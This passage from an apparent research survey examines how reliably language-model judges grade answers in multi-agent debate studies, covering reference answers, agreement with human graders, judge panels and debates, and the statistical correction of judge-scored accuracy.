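| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| Phi-4 | Yes | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Phi-4 | No | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.57 |

When a judge could not answer a question itself, its marks were close to useless without a human-written reference. A reference written by the judge hardly helped, presumably because it repeated the judge's mistake. With a human-written reference, the judge agreed with humans about as well on these questions as on the others. Krumdick and colleagues also found that a small judge, Qwen 2.5 7B, agreed with humans more when given good references than GPT-4o did when given model-written ones.

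The human references have a slight advantage in this comparison because the annotators saw the same references while marking. Some of the extra agreement may reflect shared wording rather than better judgement, but that can hardly explain a rise from 0.07 to 0.57.

Without a reference answer, judges tend to err by accepting wrong answers. *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer* (Kranti and Vajjala, 2026) reports this result from tests in three languages. Badshah (2026) likewise reports that ungrounded judges systematically accept wrong answers and invent reasons to support them. In a debate, this bias is worse than excessive strictness, because agents usually try to make their answers convincing and a judge from the same model family may share the misconception behind a wrong answer. If the agents all answer that Mercury has the shortest day, a judge that has the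 same misconception will mark their unanimous error as correct.

A reference does not always help a judge. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* compared judges that had to find factual errors in summaries of news articles. A judge given only a human-written reference summary scored 0.552, slightly below the 0.565 of a judge given neither the reference nor the article. Two good summaries of an article can mention different facts, so the judge marked correct sentences as errors because their facts were missing from the reference. On questions with a single correct answer, the same paper found that the reference did help. With the reference answer, the judge caught 88.2% of invented answers and wrongly flagged only 4.4% of correct ones. With background knowledge instead of the reference, it caught 85.0% of invented answers.

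The rate of false alarms is low partly because a correct answer to such a question largely repeats the reference. The Jupiter question is of this type, as are most questions in debate studies. Biographies like those Du and colleagues had their agents write are closer to the summaries, and to mark them a judge needs source material rather than one model text.

When a question has no reference answer, the main alternative is to let the judge search for evidence. Badshah proposes Search-Augmented Evaluation, in which the judge uses outside evidence instead of a fixed reference or its own memory. FactForm's factual note follows a similar idea but checks the answer against the reference first. Both methods rely less on the reference and more on search results, which can also be missing, out of date or wrong.

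## How closely judges agree with human graders

People who mark the same free-text answers often disagree, so a judge's agreement with one person means little unless we know how well two people agree. A kappa of 0.80 between judge and human is good if two careful humans also reach 0.80, but poor if they reach 0.95. *CulturalRiddles* (Nguyen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of agreement on thousands of answers.

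### Three routes to a score

Native speakers wrote 6,191 riddles for 62 communities, each defined by a language and a country, such as Spanish in Peru. Every riddle has a short reference answer. One German riddle asks for the name of "the German 9/11". Germans write the day before the month, so the date is 9 November, and the reference answer is "Schicksalstag" ("day of fate").

Twenty-eight model configurations each answered 6,090 of the riddles once, which produced 170,520 responses. The models did not debate, but marking a short free-text answer against a reference is the same task as marking one agent's answer in one round. Responses are scored 0 for incorrect, 1 for admitting not to know, 2 for partially correct and 3 for correct, and only 3s count towards accuracy.

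| Route | Share of responses | Procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 18.9% | Exact matches get 3, empty outputs 0 and plain "I don't know" replies 1 |
| Native speakers | 59.1% | People score each distinct answer to a riddle once |
| Two judges | About 20% | The score counts only if both judges give the same one |
| No score | 1.8% | The judges disagree or return no verdict |

The native-speaker annotators labelled 68,067 distinct answers. Because models often gave identical answers, these labels covered 100,769 responses. The annotators started with the ten most common unscored answers to each riddle and did not see which models had written them. The judges, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, received the same information and guidelines, although the annotators could also ask other community members about an unclear reference.

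The rules removed exact matches before anyone compared judges with humans, so the agreement figures cover only the answers that needed some judgement. The same judge would tend to show higher agreement in a study that kept exact matches in its sample.

### Agreement on correctness

In 19 communities, a second native speaker independently marked some of the answers. This gave 4,018 answers with marks from two humans and both judges.

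| Pair of graders | Kappa, correct or not | Weighted kappa, four-point score |
|---|---|---|
| Two humans | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| One judge and one human | 0.79–0.81 | 0.79–0.83 |

Weighted kappa penalises large differences in score more than small ones. The first human figure has a margin of about ±0.04, so on this measure the judges are indistinguishable from a second human grader. Adding ten marked examples to the judges' prompt changed kappa by at most about 0.01.

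On a larger sample of 25,370 answers from 57 communities, the judges' agreement with human graders on correctness was 0.83 to 0.84. That sample gives more weight to answers that many models produced, so the rise does not necessarily mean that the judges did better. The human benchmark is also incomplete, because most of the hardest communities had no second annotator. Where there were two, their agreement ranged from 0.59 for Ukrainian to 1.00 for Luganda.

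Judges and humans tended to find the same answers difficult. The humans disagreed about correctness on 27% of the answers on which the judges disagreed, compared with about 3% of the others. A research team with little time for human marking could start with the answers on which two judges disagree.

### Errors that an average kappa hides

The two judges shared about two thirds of their errors. These errors were concentrated in certain kinds of answer, which a single kappa value cannot show.

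The judges wrongly rejected many valid answers that differed from the reference. Each judge rejected 25 to 29% of these answers, compared with about 5% of those that humans had labelled simply as correct. This happened even though the judges' prompt stated that an answer could differ from the reference and still be correct if it fitted the clues.

False acceptances were common among the strongest models' answers. On its own, Gemini 3.5 Flash accepted 24.6% of the Gemini 3.1 Pro answers that humans had rejected (a specificity of about 75%) and 19.8% of the rejected answers from GPT-5.5. Both judges accepted the same wrong answer in 9.0% of cases for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 6.9% for GPT-5.5.

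Favouritism towards a related model cannot fully explain this, because neither judge is from the same family as GPT-5.5. A more likely reason is that strong models' mistakes are more plausible. One riddle in Konkani, an Indian language, asks for a layered sweet made at Christmas. The reference answer is "bebinca", but GPT-5.5 answered "kuswar", the platter of Christmas sweets that includes it. Nguyen and colleagues also found that each judge accepted about 58% of the wrong answers whose wording was closest to the reference.

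Both patterns suggest that the judges rely too much on resemblance to the reference. In a debate, they would penalise an agent that found an unexpected correct answer and accept some almost correct answers from a strong agent. A comparison of strong and weak agents would then exaggerate the difference between them.

Agreement also varied by community, from a kappa of 0.65 for Swahili to 0.98 for Belarusian and Catalan. These figures appear to come from a rule that keeps the human score whenever the two judges disagree, which overstates how well the judges agree with humans. Even so, agreement for Swahili was low enough that Nguyen and colleagues recommended extra review by native speakers.

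### Agreement on the type of answer

The annotators also chose among 13 response types, such as "hallucinated", "too broad" and "different valid answer". The two humans' kappa on these types was only 0.31, or 0.41 with partial credit when they chose different types within the same score. The judges' agreement with humans on types was similarly low, at 0.38 to 0.52.

Nguyen and colleagues blame guidelines that left too much to interpretation, especially on the boundary between "hallucinated" and "right category, wrong entity". In the German riddle, for example, one model answered "11 September 2001", and the annotator chose "right category, wrong entity". Another model made essentially the same mistake, answering "the attack of 11 September 2001", but its answer was labelled "other", with a note that the model had misread the date format.

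People can therefore agree closely that an answer is wrong while often disagreeing about the type of error. Testing a judge only on correctness doesn't show whether it can assign error labels.

### Fifty-four judges and three annotators

Han and colleagues tested whether a judge's marks would stand out among those of a group of human graders. They used 1,994 answers to questions from six datasets, which range from Wikipedia passages to technical support and company documents. Four models wrote the answers, some from memory and some with source documents.

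Three annotators scored every answer against its reference, giving 1 if the answer fully addressed the question, 0.5 if it partly did, and 0 if it failed to or contradicted the facts. All had degrees and experience with similar work, and they had to reach 80% accuracy in a pilot before continuing. Agreement between pairs of annotators averaged a kappa of 0.801.

The first step of the test requires a correlation of at least 0.80 between the judge's scores and the average human scores. Of the 54 judges, 36 passed this step. Correlation is a weak test on its own because it doesn't detect whether a judge is harsher or more lenient than the humans by a constant amount. A judge that scored every answer 0.3 below the human average would still correlate perfectly with it.

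The second step therefore uses kappa:

$$z = \frac{\bar{\kappa}_{\text{judge}} - \mu_{\text{human}}}{\sigma_{\text{human}}}$$

Here $\bar{\kappa}_{\text{judge}}$ is the judge's average kappa with the three annotators, and $\mu_{\text{human}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{human}}$ are the mean and standard deviation of the human kappas. Han and colleagues call a judge "human-like" if $z$ is between −1 and 1, and "super-consistent" if it is above 1. They found 23 human-like judges and four super-consistent ones. The table shows some of their 2025 results.

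| Judge | Correlation | Kappa | z | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.879 | 0.813 | 1.45 | Super-consistent |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.879 | 0.812 | 1.34 | Super-consistent |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.874 | 0.806 | 0.90 | Human-like |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.862 | 0.790 | 0.31 | Human-like |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.847 | 0.768 | −0.44 | Human-like |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.831 | 0.753 | −0.96 | Human-like |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.823 | 0.754 | −1.31 | Fails |
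| GPT-4o | 0.818 | 0.728 | −1.55 | Fails |
| GPT-5 (chat version) | 0.809 | 0.720 | −1.85 | Fails |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.020 | 0.005 | −54.74 | Fails |

Neither size nor general ability predicts the ranking well. Gemma 3 27B agreed with the annotators more than Llama 3.1 405B did, and the chat version of GPT-5 agreed less than GPT-4.5 did. The top judge, Mixtral 8x22B, had also written some of the answers, but the results do not show whether this helped it.

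The kappas are more informative than the categories. The standard deviation comes from only three pairs of annotators, and small differences decide which judges pass. Mixtral 8x7B failed with a slightly higher kappa than Qwen2.5 32B, which passed. The baseline is also unclear. GPT-4.1 had a kappa of 0.792, below the human average of 0.801, but its $z$ was +0.41. Han and colleagues explain that the human average changes with the judge in the group, but this does not follow from their printed formula. Measured against the human average of 0.801, five of the 54 judges agreed with the annotators more than the annotators agreed with one another, and another 23 came within 0.05.

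A judge can beat human agreement without doing anything strange. Suppose half of the answers are correct and each human marks 90% of them properly, making mistakes independently of the others. Two humans then agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$$

Suppose two humans grade answers as right or wrong, each is accurate 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They would agree on 82% of the answers. With chance agreement at 0.5, their kappa would be 0.64. A judge that never made a mistake would agree with each human on 90% of the answers, for a kappa of 0.80. It would look "super-consistent" only because it was more accurate than they were. Han and colleagues leave open whether their four super-consistent judges are more reliable than humans or ignore nuances on which people reasonably differ. The calculation makes greater reliability plausible, but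 only if the humans' mistakes really are independent.

### Whether a judge can replace a human grader

Calderon and colleagues (2025) proposed the alternative annotator test, a more direct procedure that tests whether a judge could replace a human grader chosen at random from the group. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) applied it to exam essays in German law, where experienced graders disagree widely.

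The test sets one human reviewer aside and compares both that reviewer's scores and the judge's scores with those of the remaining reviewers. Suppose three reviewers give an essay 48, 55 and 70 points out of 100, and the judge gives it 58. If the test sets aside the third reviewer, the judge's 58 is closer to the other two scores than that reviewer's 70, so the judge wins on this essay.

Over all the essays that reviewer $j$ marked, $\rho_j^f$ is the share on which the judge was at least as close as the reviewer, and $\rho_j^h$ is the share on which the reviewer was at least as close as the judge. The judge beats reviewer $j$ if a statistical test supports

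$$\rho_j^f > \rho_j^h - \varepsilon$$

The allowance $\varepsilon$ lets the judge do slightly worse than a person because the judge is cheaper. Nagl and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to 0.15, the value for skilled annotators who are not experts. The test repeats the comparison for every reviewer, and the winning rate $\omega$ is the share of reviewers that the judge beats. The judge passes if $\omega$ is at least 0.5.

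The sample had 45 essays on 15 exam tasks. For each task, one person wrote an essay without AI, another wrote one with AI help, and a model wrote the third. Three reviewers from a pool of five marked each essay without knowing its origin. They and the main judge, GPT-5.4-mini (May 2026), used the same 100-point scheme, with 50 as the pass mark. The highest and lowest human marks for the same essay were 23.9 points apart on average.

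| GPT-5.4-mini and the reviewers | 30 essays by people | 15 essays by models |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the average human mark | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Average distance from that mark | 10.8 points | 13.1 points |
| Kappa for pass or fail | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Average share of essays on which the judge was at least as close | 0.62 | 0.41 |
| Winning rate $\omega$ | 0.60 | 0.00 |

Nagl and colleagues' headline kappa of 0.60 covers only essays written by people, with or without AI help. Debate answers all come from models, so the second column is the relevant one here, and its results are worse on every measure.

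Five other judges marked the same essays. On the essays written by people, Claude Opus 4.7 also had a winning rate of 0.60. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 0.40, while DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.5-397B reached at most 0.20. All six judges did worse on the essays written by models.

The sample is too small to determine which judges pass. Calderon and colleagues recommend 50 to 100 items per reviewer, but these reviewers had between 7 and 21. With five reviewers, one more win or loss changes the winning rate by 0.20, and no judge's confidence interval ruled out a failure. The winning rate of zero on model-written essays is also weaker evidence than it seems, because each reviewer marked only about nine of them on average, too few for the test to confirm a win easily. The lower correlation and kappa also suggest weaker agreement on these essays, but they come from the same 15 essays.

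The test is also easier to pass when the human graders are inconsistent, because each grader's marks are then often far from the others'. Passing means that the judge would fit into this particular group, not that its marks are accurate, so a debate study that uses the test should report how far apart the humans were.

### Why the figures range so widely

Goloburda and colleagues (2026) reported 98 to 100% agreement between GPT-5, their judge, and humans. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) reported kappas of 0.81 and 0.73 between GPT-4o and two human raters. The lowest agreement was a kappa of 0.14 on correctness, reported in a 2026 evaluation of JAMN Bot, a policy assistant.

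Part of this spread comes from the questions. Goloburda and colleagues used short factual questions. For those with a single right answer, annotators had searched the web to confirm that the question was unambiguous and the answer true, and had rewritten or dropped any that failed. This removed two common causes of disagreement before grading began.

Ibrahim and colleagues had harder answers to grade. They trained models to sound warmer, then tested them on trivia, medical questions, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The models replied in conversational prose and often surrounded the answer with reassurance. When asked whether vegetarian foods in shops commonly contain hidden meat, one warm model replied that many "can sometimes" contain it and advised checking the labels. Two careful people could disagree about whether that reply endorses the false claim.

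Their validation sample was also small. Humans checked 235 responses to these questions, spread across models, datasets and outcomes, while the main analysis covered 439,960 observations from the judge. The sample can show that the judge is broadly sound, but it includes so few responses from each model and dataset that a weakness in one of them could easily go unnoticed.

The 98% is raw agreement, and the corresponding kappa depends on what share of answers the judge and human each marked correct. If each marked half of the answers correct, kappa would be 0.96. If each marked 95% correct, it would be about 0.79, no better than the result for the riddles. The kappa of 0.14 is just as hard to interpret without the underlying counts.

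A pass mark can also turn a small difference in scores into a disagreement. In BenGER, an essay that gets 49 points from one grader and 51 from another fails with the first and passes with the second. GPT-5.4-mini's marks were typically more than ten points from the human average, so many essays near the pass mark could land on either side of it. Short factual answers are rarely borderline in this way.

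Changing the judge can have a larger effect than any of these differences. Han and colleagues tested judges on identical answers and found kappas from 0.005 to 0.813. Very small models account for most of that range, and the better-known large models mostly scored between 0.70 and 0.81. For a capable judge, the difficulty of the answers and the consistency of the human graders probably matter more than which model is used.

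These results support using a capable judge for debates on short factual questions with checked references, where it should agree with a person about as closely as two people agree with each other. They give much less support for using one to grade long arguments or open-ended advice. In either case, the validation sample should come from the debate itself and include later rounds, when agents discuss one another's answers and their responses may be harder to mark.

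### Mistakes that judges and humans share

A judge's agreement with human graders cannot reveal errors that both make, such as following a faulty reference. A more accurate judge can even get a lower agreement score. If 5 of 100 answers have faulty references and the humans follow all of them, a judge that does the same can reach 100% agreement, while one that grades every answer according to the facts would reach only 95%. Adding more annotators would not help, because they would read the same faulty references.

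Han and colleagues' annotators marked answers against the same references as the judges. Their results therefore show how closely a judge applies a reference the way people do, but are little evidence of whether the references are correct. The annotators in *CulturalRiddles* could use their own knowledge and accept local answers that the reference did not mention. Comparing their grades with the judges' showed that the judges tended to reject valid alternatives.

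Judges and human graders can also make the same errors even without a faulty reference answer. A fluent explanation may persuade both a judge and a hurried annotator, and debate gives agents a reason to write persuasively. To detect such errors, some human graders need to establish the facts themselves, as Feng and colleagues' annotators did, preferably before they see the agent's reasoning or the reference answer.

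## Panels of judges and judges that debate

Using several judges can reduce marking errors, and researchers combine their verdicts in three main ways. The simplest is a majority vote. A stricter rule accepts a verdict only when all the judges agree and sends the other answers to people. CulturalRiddles similarly kept only the marks on which its two judges agreed. In the third method, the judges read one another's reasoning and can change their verdicts, so the marking itself becomes a multi-agent debate. All three methods work best when the judges make different mistakes.

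### Independent and shared errors

Suppose three judges each mark 90% of answers properly and make their mistakes independently. A majority vote is right when all three judges are right or exactly two are:

$$0.9^3 + 3 \times 0.9^2 \times 0.1 = 0.729 + 0.243 = 0.972$$

Voting therefore cuts the error rate from 10% to 2.8%. But some answers may mislead all three judges, for example because the reference answer is faulty. If 5% of answers do this, they account for half of each judge's mistakes, and voting can't correct those mistakes. The table assumes that each judge's other mistakes remain independent.

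| Share of each judge's errors common to all three | Accuracy of majority vote | Unanimous verdicts that are wrong | Answers sent to people under the unanimity rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.2% | 0.1% | 27.0% |
| Half | 94.2% | 5.8% | 14.2% |
| Four fifths | 91.9% | 8.5% | 5.9% |
| All | 90.0% | 10.0% | 0% |

Shared errors weaken the unanimity rule the most. When half of the errors are common to all three judges, about one unanimous verdict in 17 is wrong, compared with one in 730 when the errors are independent. The judges also disagree less often, so the panel looks more reliable than it is.

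Judges on real panels share many errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, close to the 0.47 implied by the second row of the table. By the formula for correlated voters, nine such judges are equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. All nine were right on 290 items, about 29% of the total, and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been expected to be wrong on less than one item. Up to 15% of the panel's unanimous verdicts were therefore wrong. This is an upper limit because judges can all be wrong without choosing the same wrong label.

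Choosing more varied judges has limited benefit. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten open-weight judges comparing pairs of responses were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones. Changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors. Researchers who accept unanimous verdicts should still have people check a sample of them.

### Sixteen small judges with reference answers

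*SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, June 2026) compared single judges, votes and debates on the same questions. Two models each answered 32,412 questions from eight datasets, giving each judge 64,824 answers to mark. The 16 judges were small models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and they were given the reference answer. A program determined the correct verdict by comparing each final answer with the reference.

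The judges gave either a quick verdict of at most 10 tokens or a long one with up to 8,192 tokens for reasoning. The best judge, Microsoft's Phi-4, reached 89.55% with quick verdicts. Phi-4-mini reached 88.22% with about a quarter of the parameters. The one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 scored only 43.15% with quick verdicts and 65.53% with long ones.

Whether reasoning helped depended on the subject. Each cell below gives a judge's accuracy with quick verdicts, then with long ones.

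| Judge | GSM-Plus (mathematics) | ARC-Challenge (science) | WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | HellaSwag (sentence completion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 96.98% → 90.32% | 88.10% → 88.14% | 93.92% → 92.70% | 79.52% → 79.24% |
| Qwen3-4B | 97.74% → 91.59% | 83.92% → 88.01% | 71.43% → 94.55% | 76.62% → 79.39% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 97.16% → 94.49% | 59.98% → 84.85% | 64.40% → 85.44% | 55.35% → 75.69% |

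Thirteen judges could give either a quick verdict or a long one. Quick verdicts were more accurate in mathematics for eight of them, and long verdicts were more accurate on general reasoning for eight. A mathematics judge often only has to compare two numbers, and more reasoning gives it more chances to go wrong. When Qwen2.5-3B reasoned at length, its errors were concentrated on partly correct solutions with wrong final answers, where it followed the plausible steps and accepted the result.

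Each dataset counts toward the overall figures in proportion to its size, and GSM-Plus and HellaSwag supply nearly two thirds of the answers. Quick verdicts give Phi-4 an overall advantage of 2.38 points, which comes mostly from GSM-Plus. A debate study with different questions could find that long verdicts work better.

Laddha and colleagues then formed all ten possible three-judge panels from the five best judges. The best panel was correct on 89.61% of 64,824 verdicts, only 0.06 points (about 39 verdicts) better than Phi-4 alone. The three worst panels each contained both reasoning versions of Phi-4 and did worse than its best member. Two closely related judges can outvote a better one when they make the same mistake.

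Laddha and colleagues attribute the small gain to errors the judges share. Some of these may actually be errors by the program that set the verdicts the judges were scored against. Matching a chosen option to the reference should be easy, yet the best judges all level off at about 88% on ARC-Challenge and just under 80% on HellaSwag. If the program misread some answers, every good judge would appear to make the same mistakes, and voting could not remove them.

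### Why debate lowered the judges' accuracy

In the debates, three judges first gave long verdicts independently. If they agreed, the debate ended. Otherwise each judge saw the others' verdicts and reasoning, criticised them and its own, and gave a new verdict. This could continue for five more rounds, after which the majority decided.

Some debates used three different models, and others used one model at three temperatures, which control how random its text is. The table compares each debate with its strongest member working alone, with both giving long verdicts.

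| Judges in the debate | Debate | Strongest member alone | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini, three copies | 86.92% | 87.61% | −0.69 |
| Qwen3-4B, three copies | 87.04% | 87.81% | −0.77 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, three copies | 75.59% | 76.37% | −0.78 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, three copies | 78.01% | 79.91% | −1.90 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, three copies | 62.96% | 65.53% | −2.57 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen3-1.7B | 83.89% | 85.96% | −2.07 |
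| Qwen3-4B, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3-1.7B | 84.52% | 87.81% | −3.29 |

Three more mixed debates, which had to run with a shorter token limit, also scored below their strongest members.

The debate ends if the judges' first verdicts are unanimous, so only split verdicts can change. In the Qwen3-4B debates, a correct judge abandoned its verdict because of incorrect reasoning in 35 to 40% of the split cases. Laddha and colleagues blame the instruction to criticise, which they say made a judge less confident in its own verdict when it faced two opposing arguments. For example, suppose the reference is "Jupiter" and the answer is "the fifth planet from the Sun". One judge accepts it, and two reject it because the wording differs. After reading their objections, the first judge rejects it too.

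That flip does not explain the whole loss, because the two wrong judges would have won a vote anyway. Debate does worse than a vote only when a wrong judge persuades a correct majority. Laddha and colleagues compare debates with the strongest member judging alone rather than with a vote on the first verdicts, so part of the loss may come from weaker or more random members. Qwen3-4B's two partners in the last row, for instance, scored 76.89% and 85.96% alone. These debates were a poor substitute for one good judge, but the comparison does not measure how much harm the discussion itself did.

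### A debate that made a judge more precise

*VeRA* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite result in a side study of 195 candidate answers to 58 hard competition math problems. Each problem had one hand-checked correct answer and two or three wrong ones. The procedure it describes gives the judges no reference answer.

The single judge was OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at low reasoning effort. The debate used five copies of the same model with different tasks, such as solving the problem independently, checking whether a theorem applied, and testing boundary cases. In each round, every judge had to respond to an opposing claim and carry out a new check. A judge could find an answer supported, refuted or insufficiently justified, and the panel accepted it only if at least three judges found it supported. The debate lasted up to five rounds, for a maximum of 25 calls to the model per answer.

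| Average of three runs | Single judge | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Precision (share of accepted answers that are correct) | 55.1% | 92.5% |
| Sensitivity | 52.3% | 63.8% |
| Specificity | 82.0% | 97.8% |
| False acceptances | 24.7 | 3.0 |
| False rejections | 27.7 | 21.0 |
| Problems with every candidate marked properly | 19.3 of 58 | 34.7 of 58 |

The debate raised precision and also accepted more of the correct answers, so a stricter acceptance rule alone would not explain the gain. It still rejected over a third of the correct answers. Cheng and colleagues found that some of these were too hard to check, some drew mistaken objections, and others left the judges with mixed evidence.

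### What could explain the difference

The two studies differ in at least four ways: access to a reference, difficulty, judge strength and computation.

The reference probably matters a great deal. A judge with a reference has little left to discover, but when a problem is unsolved, another attempt can reveal a missed case or a wrong step. VeRA's difficulty also left more room for improvement. Rejecting every answer would have scored 70.3% overall, and the single GPT-5.2 judge scored only 73.1%.

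Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, studied a task between these two. Three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat, acting as a skeptic, an advocate and a subject expert, debated whether a supplied text supported a claim. Across six datasets, the panel's score ranged from 4.4 points below to 8.5 points above that of a single GPT-5 mini judge. The panel and the single judge used different models, so these differences don't isolate the effect of debate. On VitaminC, one of the six datasets, the panel scored 85.3%, compared with 76.8% for GPT-5 mini and 90.9% for a single reasoning model.

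Second-round arguments in the panel typically added little to the first round, and the advocate's and expert's errors were correlated at 0.67 to 0.93. Ji concludes that the debate mostly moved the threshold for accepting a claim, which helped on some datasets and hurt on others. The same could easily happen when judges debate a short answer and can see the reference.

Judge strength is a less convincing explanation on its own. *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection* (Hu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compared debates among seven copies of a model with votes among seven copies. The strongest model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, did better with debate on all six benchmarks, but Gemma-3-4B, one of the weakest, also did better on five and tied on the sixth. Qwen and Llama models of intermediate strength had mixed results, including a fall from 81.8% to 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B on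 BIG-Bench. Most differences were small compared with their standard errors.

Extra computation could account for much of VeRA's gain. If five judges had the single judge's average sensitivity and specificity and made their errors independently, a majority vote would accept about 54% of the correct answers and 4% of the wrong ones, for a precision of about 84%. This estimate is optimistic because errors from copies of one model would be less independent, but voting alone might still close much of the gap. Cheng and colleagues don't compare VeRA with a vote that uses the same number of calls, and they attribute the gain to the whole system, including its extra computation.

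Computation does not always fully explain debate's advantage, though. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* compared ways of finding errors in model responses at equal token budgets. Debate beat repeated judgements by one model when the debaters had to add missing evidence, check their own claims and support them with quotations that a program matched against the source. When the debaters instead sought agreement, they scored close to the average of their individual scores, and the stronger debater often abandoned a correct judgement.

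The most likely explanation is that debate helps when judges can contribute new checks, and that VeRA's judges needed such checks and had the budget to run them. A direct test would run the VeRA debate with and without reference answers and compare each version with a 25-call vote. For short factual answers with checked references, SLMJURY is the closer match, and its results favour one strong judge.

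### When judges should stop debating

Hu and colleagues also proposed a rule for ending debates early. After each round, they count how many of the seven judges are right on each question and fit a curve to the distribution of these counts. They compute the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between the cumulative curves for successive rounds. The debate stops once this statistic has stayed below 0.05 for two consecutive rounds.

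The rule stopped debates after two to eight rounds, and accuracy was at most 1.03 points lower than with all ten. But the rule counts correct judges, so it works only where the right verdicts are already known. A researcher could use it on a sample that humans have marked to choose a number of rounds, and then use that number for the remaining answers.

Hu and colleagues also prove that debate is more accurate than an initial majority vote under certain assumptions. At least one judge must start from the right interpretation of the task, and the judges' responses must be independent once the interpretation is fixed. Shared biases violate the independence assumption. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, debate scored below the initial vote in 6 of 22 comparisons.

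After two rounds of debate on JudgeBench, a test of judges, the seven judges tended to be either all correct or all wrong. A study that uses the unanimity rule should therefore apply it to the verdicts judges give before they debate, because agreement afterward may only show that they have persuaded one another.

### Strict and lenient judges on subjective scores

Debating judges have no single correct score to converge on when they grade essays and summaries. In August 2026, Song, Kim and colleagues tested such debates on 600 Korean essays and 700 English summaries in *Beyond Consensus*. Six judge models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 27B, gave scores from 1 to 5, which the researchers compared with human scores.

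The main debate paired a strict judge with a lenient one. They scored each text separately, read each other's scores and reasons, and revised over four rounds. The final score was the average of their last scores. In the table, error is the root mean square error, a typical distance from the human score that gives extra weight to large misses. Rank correlation measures how closely the judges' ranking of the texts matches the human ranking.

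| Procedure | Essays: error | Essays: rank correlation | Summaries: error | Summaries: rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single judge | 0.644 | 0.504 | 0.682 | 0.458 |
| Strict judge alone | 0.973 | 0.499 | 0.884 | 0.447 |
| Debate between two neutral judges | 0.733 | 0.451 | 0.687 | 0.447 |
| Debate between strict and lenient judges | 0.935 | 0.424 | 0.813 | 0.409 |
| Strict–lenient debate with scores hidden | 1.040 | 0.399 | 0.994 | 0.368 |

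When Song and colleagues had a strict and a lenient judge debate essay scores, the strict judge dominated. Essays received an average of 3.49 from humans and 3.35 from a single judge, but only 2.90 from the debate. This was well below the midpoint between the strict and lenient judges' separate scores, so averaging does not explain it. Hiding the numerical scores made the results worse, which is evidence that the judges were not merely anchoring on each other's numbers. When different models played the two roles, none of the four pairings tested beat the best single judge.

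Song and colleagues blame the unequal roles more than the discussion. The errors support this, since two neutral judges had much lower error than a strict and a lenient one. The essay rankings support it less clearly, because debate between neutral judges accounts for about two thirds of the fall in rank correlation. A strict judge working alone ranked the texts almost as well as an ordinary judge, so a researcher could correct much of its harshness by adding a constant to its scores, but this would not correct the ranking after a debate.

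Roles can also change verdicts on short answers. In SLMJURY, an instruction to be lenient cut the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B's quick verdicts from 86.79% to 76.59%, while Qwen3-14B's accuracy barely changed. Anyone who gives judges different roles should first test each role separately against human marks.

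## How judge errors distort accuracy and counts of changed answers

A judge can agree with human graders on nearly nine answers in ten and still produce an accuracy figure that is off by ten percentage points. *Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) used OpenAI's GPT-4o both to answer questions about South Korean fire-safety law, such as whether an open-air corridor counts towards a building's floor area, and to judge the answers. As the judge, GPT-4o compared each answer with the fire agency's official reply and returned 1 if the answer was correct and sufficiently comprehensive, and 0 otherwise. Two of the paper's authors also rated the answers, and their agreement with each other had a kappa of 0.88.

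| | Humans: correct | Humans: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% | 62.1% |
| Judge: wrong | 10.8% | 27.1% | 37.9% |
| Total | 72.0% | 28.0% | 100% |

The judge and the humans agreed on 88.3% of the answers, but the judge put accuracy at 62.1% and the humans put it at 72.0%. The judge rejected right answers more often than it accepted wrong ones, so its errors did not cancel out and its accuracy figure was 9.9 points too low. More than a quarter of the answers it marked wrong were right.

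### From observed accuracy to true accuracy

The answers that a judge accepts are a mixture. It accepts correct answers at a rate equal to its sensitivity ($Se$) and wrong answers at a rate of one minus its specificity ($Sp$). If $\theta$ is the true accuracy, the share of answers that the judge marks correct is

$$p = \theta \, Se + (1-\theta)(1-Sp)$$

In the statute study, sensitivity is 61.2/72.0, or 0.85, and specificity is 27.1/28.0, or 0.968. Solving the equation for $\theta$ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

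$$\hat\theta = \frac{p + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1} = \frac{0.621 + 0.968 - 1}{0.85 + 0.968 - 1} = 0.720$$

This match with the human figure was guaranteed, because the judge's score and its error rates came from the same sample. The correction is useful for answers that no human has marked. For example, the judge scored GPT-4o at 59.0% when the model had the relevant legal documents and at 44.0% when a search system picked the documents. If the same error rates hold in both conditions, the true accuracies are about 68.2% and 49.9%, and the gap between them grows from 15.0 to 18.3 points.

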